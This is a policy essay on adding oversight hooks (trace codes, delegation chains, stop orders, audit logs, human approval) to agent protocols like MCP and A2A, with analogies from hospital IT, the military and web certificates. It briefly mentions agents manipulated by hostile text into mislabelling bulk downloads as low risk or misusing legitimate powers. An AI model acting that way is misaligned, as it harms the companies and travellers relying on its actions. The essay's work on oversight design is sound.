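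In the sample exchange, an analyst's agent asks for North American sales figures for one quarter. The tool's description prohibits the agent from keeping the results in its long-term memory and requires the company to keep audit records for at least 365 days. The response and the audit entry carry the same reference, so an investigator can match them. The memory rule would have been useful to the VA, which took nearly two years to deal with wrong drug data that had already spread.

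The calling agent states the risk level in its request. The tool's owner needs its own estimate, because a manipulated agent could label a bulk download as low risk. Both designs depend on a registry that many companies trust. Zou and colleagues compare their registry to the authorities that issue website certificates, and accept that a break-in at the registry would be catastrophic. They exclude from their scope a common failure in which hostile text causes an agent to misuse powers it legitimately has.

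### What the checks cost

Neither paper reports measured overhead. Zou and colleagues leave performance tests to later work, and SMCP's reference software is still only planned. Measurements of similar systems suggest that the added computation is small.

*AIP* (2026) describes signed delegation tokens for MCP and A2A. Creating and checking the tokens added less than a millisecond to a tool call on a single machine. In ten trials in which one agent delegated work to another, this took less than 0.13% of the total time, nearly all of which went to the AI model and other processing. The design also rejected every attempt to delegate a job with its purpose left blank, which would have weakened the audit trail. But it is fast partly because it checks tokens without contacting the server that issued them, so the timings don't include finding out whether a token has been revoked.

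*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured a working product that writes its audit records to a database. A typical write took 6.34 milliseconds, and a typical check of whether an action needed approval took 1.27. At those speeds, a rebooking with 40 recorded and checked actions would take about 0.3 seconds longer. The figures come from only 20 writes and 34 checks, and a busy system could be slower.

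Human review takes far more staff time. If a travel company handles 2,000 rebookings a day and pauses 5% of them for a three-minute review, staff spend five hours a day on reviews. Pausing 50% would take 50 hours. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed permissions and chained logs, is unusual in planning to measure this burden. It plans to test how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request, because oversight that staff bypass is "oversight in name only". It also aims to keep logs 100% complete even when researchers restart the system or cut off part of it. None of these tests has results yet.

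### The argument for thin protocols

Many engineers would leave most of these hooks out of the protocol. HTTP, which carries web pages, has no rules about bank transfers or medical records. Banks and hospitals added their own on top, and each could change them without asking everyone else. In the 1990s, HTTP's designers reserved code 402 for payments, but they never defined how to use it, and hardly anyone used it for decades. An agent standard written in 2026 could easily end up with several unused features like this.

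deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, calls MCP and A2A "useful carriers" that don't by themselves solve authorisation, provenance or accountability. The paper's remedy is better design inside each company, which decides what every agent may do, who owns it and when a human must approve. In a simulation of 10,000 business tasks, this approach completed 70.6% safely, compared with 50.8% for a system with heavy controls and poor design. The simulation reflects deVadoss's own assumptions and compares ways of organising agents, so it says little about which fields a protocol should carry. Even Kang and Diponegoro, who want far more governance, would put it in a new layer.

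The argument against standardizing policy is strong. A nuclear regulator and an airline need different rules about when an agent should ask a person, so no committee should set the $200 threshold for both. Each compulsory field is also another thing companies can get wrong, and many already publish Agent Cards that other agents can't read.

Relying on each company's governance layer works less well for information that has to pass through a whole chain of agents. A person who uses a bank's website deals directly with the bank, which knows the customer and keeps the records. But a traveller's request can reach a payment firm through two other companies' agents, one of them an airline's. The payment firm can't use a limit or a trace code that the airline's agent dropped, however good its own governance layer is. The protocol should therefore define how to carry a trace code, a parent task,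 a delegation chain, a stop order and a request for human approval, and let each company decide what to do with them.

Supporters of thin protocols can reply that extensions already allow this. Google's *A2A Extensions* says that anyone can define and publish one. But if ten companies each invent their own field for a spending limit, 45 pairs of companies again have to work out each other's formats. Even the names of proposals are starting to overlap. Fane (2026), an internet draft on agent identity, has to call its proposal "OpenA2A AIP" because other drafts also use the abbreviation AIP.

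Companies also often leave out optional features. In June 2025, MCP introduced elicitation, a standard way for a server to ask an agent's user a question, but agents built with Cloudflare's toolkit could not answer such requests until July 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026). A proposal would add the same feature to Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, because developers have to improvise without it. On the web, browser makers began adding a "Do Not Track" header around 2010 so that people could ask websites not to track them. Websites were free to ignore it, most did, and the W3C closed its working group on the subject in 2019.

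Standards should make hooks compulsory in stages, since most have had little or no testing between companies. MCP's maintainers took this approach with elicitation. They introduced the rules on what users must see as recommendations, then made them compulsory in the next version, about five months later. Trace codes and parent tasks could go first, because they take little work to add and engineers understand them well. Stop orders that cross company boundaries need trials before they become part of a standard.

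### What a company can do alone

Even without a new standard, the travel company can keep a full event record, publish an incident contact, check that its own monitors are running and ask the traveller before its agent spends money. It can also give each of its agents an identity, though this helps other companies only if they can verify that identity.

Companies need to agree on an oversight function when one of them must read, copy or obey what another sends. The airline has to pass on the trace code and the delegation chain. Both companies have to mean the same thing by "payment data may not be stored". A stop order needs the most agreement, because the airline and the payment firm have to accept it, act on it, report back and know whose orders to accept. Two companies can settle this in a contract, but an airline that takes requests from thousands of unfamiliar agents can't negotiate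 with each one.

A company can still pressure its partners. A2A lets an agent mark an extension as required, as Google Cloud's list of fields shows. The payment firm could refuse any charge above $100 unless it includes a trace code and a token naming a person. The firm would lose little business at first because smaller charges would still go through, and the airline would have a reason to add the fields.

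## Who can make agent standards carry oversight functions?

A payment firm can set terms for the charges it accepts, but it can't change what A2A requires of other companies. The protocol's maintainers decide that. Since August 2026 they have worked under the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

In February 2026 the foundation had eight top-level members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a seat on the Technical Committee. Nalley (2026) writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that this committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Nalley, who works for Amazon Web Services, chairs the Governing Board, which sets the foundation's direction. By October the foundation had 305 members, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026). NIST had just joined as an Associate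 Member, a class made up mostly of universities, nonprofits and public bodies.

The committee doesn't write either protocol, so if it wanted every A2A message to carry a trace code, it would have to persuade A2A's own steering committee. It has more power over new projects, because it could refuse any that lacked certain oversight functions.

The foundation also has seven working groups, which can only make proposals to the board and the committee. Three deal with oversight, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*. People from Cisco and Datadog lead a group on observability and traceability, which covers audits and matching records across systems. IBM and SAP lead one on identity and how permissions pass between agents. IBM and JP Morgan Chase lead one that maps agents' risks to laws such as the EU AI Act. Cisco and Datadog sell monitoring software, so they have a commercial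 reason to want traces that work everywhere. Travellers and other people who might need the records have no obvious representative among the chairs.

Work on human control is at an early stage. Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter* says that delegation over MCP depends on "ad hoc conventions", and asks a working group to decide which gaps the protocol should fill. Agentic AI Foundation's *CHAP* describes a separate protocol that records people's approvals, overrides and handoffs so that someone can replay and verify them later. CHAP can run as an MCP server, so a company can adopt it without waiting for a change to MCP, but the company's partners can also ignore it.

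In October the foundation added four projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. They cover reusable skills, model interfaces, training environments and sandboxes (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*). Only the sandbox project is close to oversight, because it isolates what an agent runs.

### The IETF and the W3C

The IETF has no members in the usual sense; engineers take part as individuals, and companies are free to ignore its standards. Work on a new subject usually starts with a "Birds of a Feather" session, which IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion. AUDIT, the proposal for joining agents' records across companies, had its session in November. The IETF agenda ruled out presenting solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a group should cover, so a finished standard is probably years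 away.

AUDIT would also solve only part of the problem, because Kühlewind and Birkholz limit it to proving afterwards what happened and put live enforcement outside its scope. It could help the traveller get her $1,400 back, but it wouldn't stop the charge.

Engineers have proposed another group, agentproto, to define building blocks for communication between agents. At its July session, the chairs said it could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. The group's supporters are relying on people who work in both the group and the open-source projects. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* says several of them already work closely with the projects to learn what the projects need.

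A narrower IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for automated programs to prove their identity to websites. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less duplication between the IETF and the W3C than their similar-sounding projects suggest. The W3C already provides the usual trace format. It also hosts a community group on agent protocols that anyone can join, but the group's reports are not W3C standards.

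### NIST's initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative cannot compel anyone to act. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes meetings with industry, searches for gaps in existing standards, and voluntary guidelines. The National Science Foundation, a partner, funds work on the security of open-source projects. NIST is also developing security tests that could help customers compare products, which might give companies a commercial reason to improve security.

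Its main work on oversight so far has been papers on agent identity and October's guidance on incidents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) lists how to log and audit agents' activity among the open design questions. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt Labs told the site that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and called for continuous testing with simulated attacks. His company sells such testing, but hospitals' experience supports him.

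NIST could have more influence through government purchasing. US law already requires federal agencies to follow some of NIST's security standards. If agencies bought only AI agents that kept a minimum event record, suppliers would have to add this feature to sell to them, and many would probably sell the same product to everyone else.

### Hospitals: payment and certification

In 2009 the US Congress offered hospitals and doctors money to use certified electronic records, and it later cut Medicare payments to those that didn't use them. The government paid more than $35 billion. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha measured the effect in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017) by comparing hospitals that qualified for the money with hospitals that didn't, such as psychiatric hospitals.

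| Hospitals | Yearly rise in adoption before the payments | Yearly rise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 percentage points | 14.2 percentage points |
| Not eligible | 0.1 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |

Annual growth in adoption rose by 11 percentage points among eligible hospitals and by about 3 points among the others, so the programme probably accounts for roughly 8 points of the increase among eligible hospitals.

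The money helped computers spread faster than connections between them. In 2016 Congress banned information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with the exchange of records, and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation for software makers and networks. Certified products also had to offer a standard FHIR interface by the end of 2022. Enforcement has been slow. The government could impose the fines from September 2023, and two years later the health department announced it would put more resources into enforcement.

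Certification included oversight functions: a product had to record who opened or changed a patient's data and protect that log from alteration. But suppliers knew what the tests would contain. In 2017 the record supplier eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle a federal case without admitting liability. The Justice Department alleged that the company should have connected its software to a full database of drug codes, but had typed in only the 16 codes in the test. It also alleged that the software failed to record users' actions accurately in its audit log. The testers had missed both faults. A technician installing the system at New York's Rikers Island jail had reported the company.

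Honest suppliers can pass a test and still sell software that works badly in a particular hospital. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020), by David Classen and colleagues, reports on a test in which hospitals entered orders for imaginary patients into their own systems, including some orders that would have been dangerous for a real patient. In 2018, when nearly all US hospitals had certified software, the systems caught about 66% of the dangerous orders, up from 54% in 2009. Hospitals with the same supplier often scored very differently, because each sets up its own warnings. The unknown queue in Spokane also came from local settings, which a supplier's laboratory test would not have included.

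A test for agents could avoid both problems by sending unfamiliar requests to systems already in service. For example, a tester could pose as a traveller, cancel a rebooking halfway through, and check with the payment firm whether the charge had stopped.

### Armed forces: certification by order

The US Defense Department requires systems that exchange data to pass an interoperability test before units use them, although a programme can get a temporary certificate or a waiver. GAO reported in *Joint Military Operations* (1998) that, despite this requirement, many command systems had no certificate and the department had no complete list of the systems that needed one.

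A more recent case concerns close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops. Ground observers and pilots exchange target and position data through digital systems, and a mistake can kill those troops. The department had approved ten changes to make these systems work together better, but GAO's *Close Air Support* (2021) found limited progress on them. The department had formally assessed only two, at exercises that didn't reproduce what an advanced enemy could do.

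The ten changes had official approval, but the board responsible for them needed members from offices with the authority to buy equipment and carry out changes. GAO recommended adding those offices, and in 2022 the department made its acquisition office and its chief information officer joint chairs. It also published a plan with timelines and sent senior officials a report on the status of every change. GAO has since closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. That means the department took the steps GAO asked for, which is weaker evidence that all ten changes work in aircraft than a test would be.

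One of those steps was a review of SAS-E, a new system for showing pilots where friendly forces were. The reviewers found that it worked properly but was "running in the background unmonitored". The staff assigned to SAS-E didn't know whether aircrews used it and couldn't judge whether it helped them.

Like the old board, the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups can recommend a trace code but can't assign engineers to build it. They also have no defence secretary above them who could order a company to build it.

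### The open internet: voluntary standards

Most internet standards spread because companies choose to use them, and a few because a powerful company refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't use them. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, is the example closest to agent oversight.

In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created more than 500 false ones. One was for Google, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, whose browsers mostly gave no warning. Google engineers then designed logs in which anyone can look up the certificates issued for a website. The IETF published the design in 2013 as an experiment. Companies that issued certificates had little reason to adopt the logs voluntarily, since the logs mainly exposed their own mistakes. In 2015, for example, Google used the logs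 to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

Google solved the problem with its Chrome browser, which more than half of web users used. Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued after April 2018 unless they were in approved logs, and the industry complied. For several years Google also required that one of those logs be its own.

A payment firm that insisted on trace codes and delegation tokens could check each message for them on arrival, just as a browser can check whether a certificate is in a log before it shows the page. The firm would have more trouble enforcing a rule that the airline must pass on stop orders, since it usually can't see whether the airline did. Browsers had the same problem with Do Not Track, because they could send the request but couldn't tell whether a website obeyed it.

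Card networks have imposed logging in this way for years. Contracts require businesses that handle card data to follow an industry security standard, PCI DSS, so the rule doesn't depend on a law. The standard requires them to keep audit logs for at least 12 months. Contracts can put logs and monitoring in place, but they don't guarantee that a company will respond usefully to an alert. The American retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. Within weeks, thieves were in its network, and they went on to steal data on about 40 million cards. Target's monitoring software raised alerts, but the company didn't act on them in time.

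### Legal duties

The EU AI Act could create demand for oversight functions through its rules on high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies that supply or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a system and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". If an airline agent stopped after giving up the Saturday seat but before issuing the Thursday ticket, the traveler would be left without a flight, which would be hard to call a safe state.

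These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The rebooking chain would probably fall outside these duties even then, because changing a flight isn't among the high-risk uses. The duties would cover a hiring chain in which an employer's agent asks a recruiter's agent to rank applicants, and that agent asks a third company's agent to check their references. The Act requires logs from the high-risk system, but it doesn't require the three companies to use a common trace code, so each could keep a lawful log that an investigator couldn't link to the others.

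Technical standards could fill that gap. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has formally listed for the purpose, authorities presume that it meets the matching part of the Act, which gives companies a strong reason to adopt whatever the standard contains. The international bodies ISO and IEC are writing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common requirements and an information model for recorded events. National standards bodies received a draft to vote on in 2025. Delays in writing such standards were one reason for postponing the Act's duties.

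Payment law may create demand sooner. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act as rules that require companies to be able to attribute and audit transactions. Under PSD2, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the payment provider must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A provider that expects many charges from agents has good reason to ask for evidence of who approved each charge.

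A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company does not. A company with poor logs could therefore lose a case it might have won. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a $1,400 overcharge.

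### Who pays and who gains

Companies can agree quickly when a feature helps them sell their products. MCP Apps, which lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation, launched seven weeks after the Agentic AI Foundation did. Nalley reports that OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all supported it by late February.

Good logs are harder to agree on because the company that pays for them may not benefit. Suppose adding trace codes, parent tasks and a full event record costs each company in the rebooking chain $50,000 a year and saves money when customers dispute charges.

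| Company | Yearly cost | Yearly saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company | $50,000 | $120,000 | +$70,000 |
| Airline | $50,000 | $10,000 | −$40,000 |
| Payment firm | $50,000 | $90,000 | +$40,000 |
| All three | $150,000 | $220,000 | +$70,000 |

Together they would gain $70,000, but the airline would lose $40,000. If the airline does nothing as a result, the link between its two tasks is missing and the other companies lose most of their savings. They could pay the airline $45,000 to take part and still gain, but such a deal is practical only among regular partners. The table also leaves out the traveller's benefit and the airline's risk that a better log will prove it was at fault.

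The incentives for identifying agents are different. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the best reason to do it, but notes that companies also have commercial reasons. An agent that compares prices and buys a ticket without seeing an advertisement or an upgrade offer threatens some business models. An airline might use the same identifier to trace a faulty booking and to turn away agents that are good at finding cheap seats.

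### The case against early mandates

MCP's short history is a good argument for governments to wait. A law passed in 2025 might have required companies to record the session identifier of every MCP connection, but MCP no longer has session identifiers. Branscombe describes how the number of competing protocols is still growing, and a government could easily choose one that few companies end up using.

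Mandates may also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found some evidence of this in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), a study of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU began enforcing its data protection law in 2018, the websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, although an effect persisted among advertising suppliers. A certification fee could do more lasting damage to people who publish free MCP servers in their spare time, because many would stop publishing them.

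Lawmakers could try to avoid these problems by requiring a result and leaving the method open, but someone still has to choose a format for records that have to cross company boundaries. A rule might, for example, require a company to show who authorised a payment, in any way it liked, and that rule wouldn't become outdated when a protocol changed. HIPAA took this approach to hospital logs, and hospitals could comply with records that nobody could combine.

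US health certification rules name a particular version of each standard, but the health department can approve newer versions that suppliers may use instead, without rewriting the rules. A first mandate for agents could work the same way. It could name a trace format that engineers already use and apply only to agents that move money.
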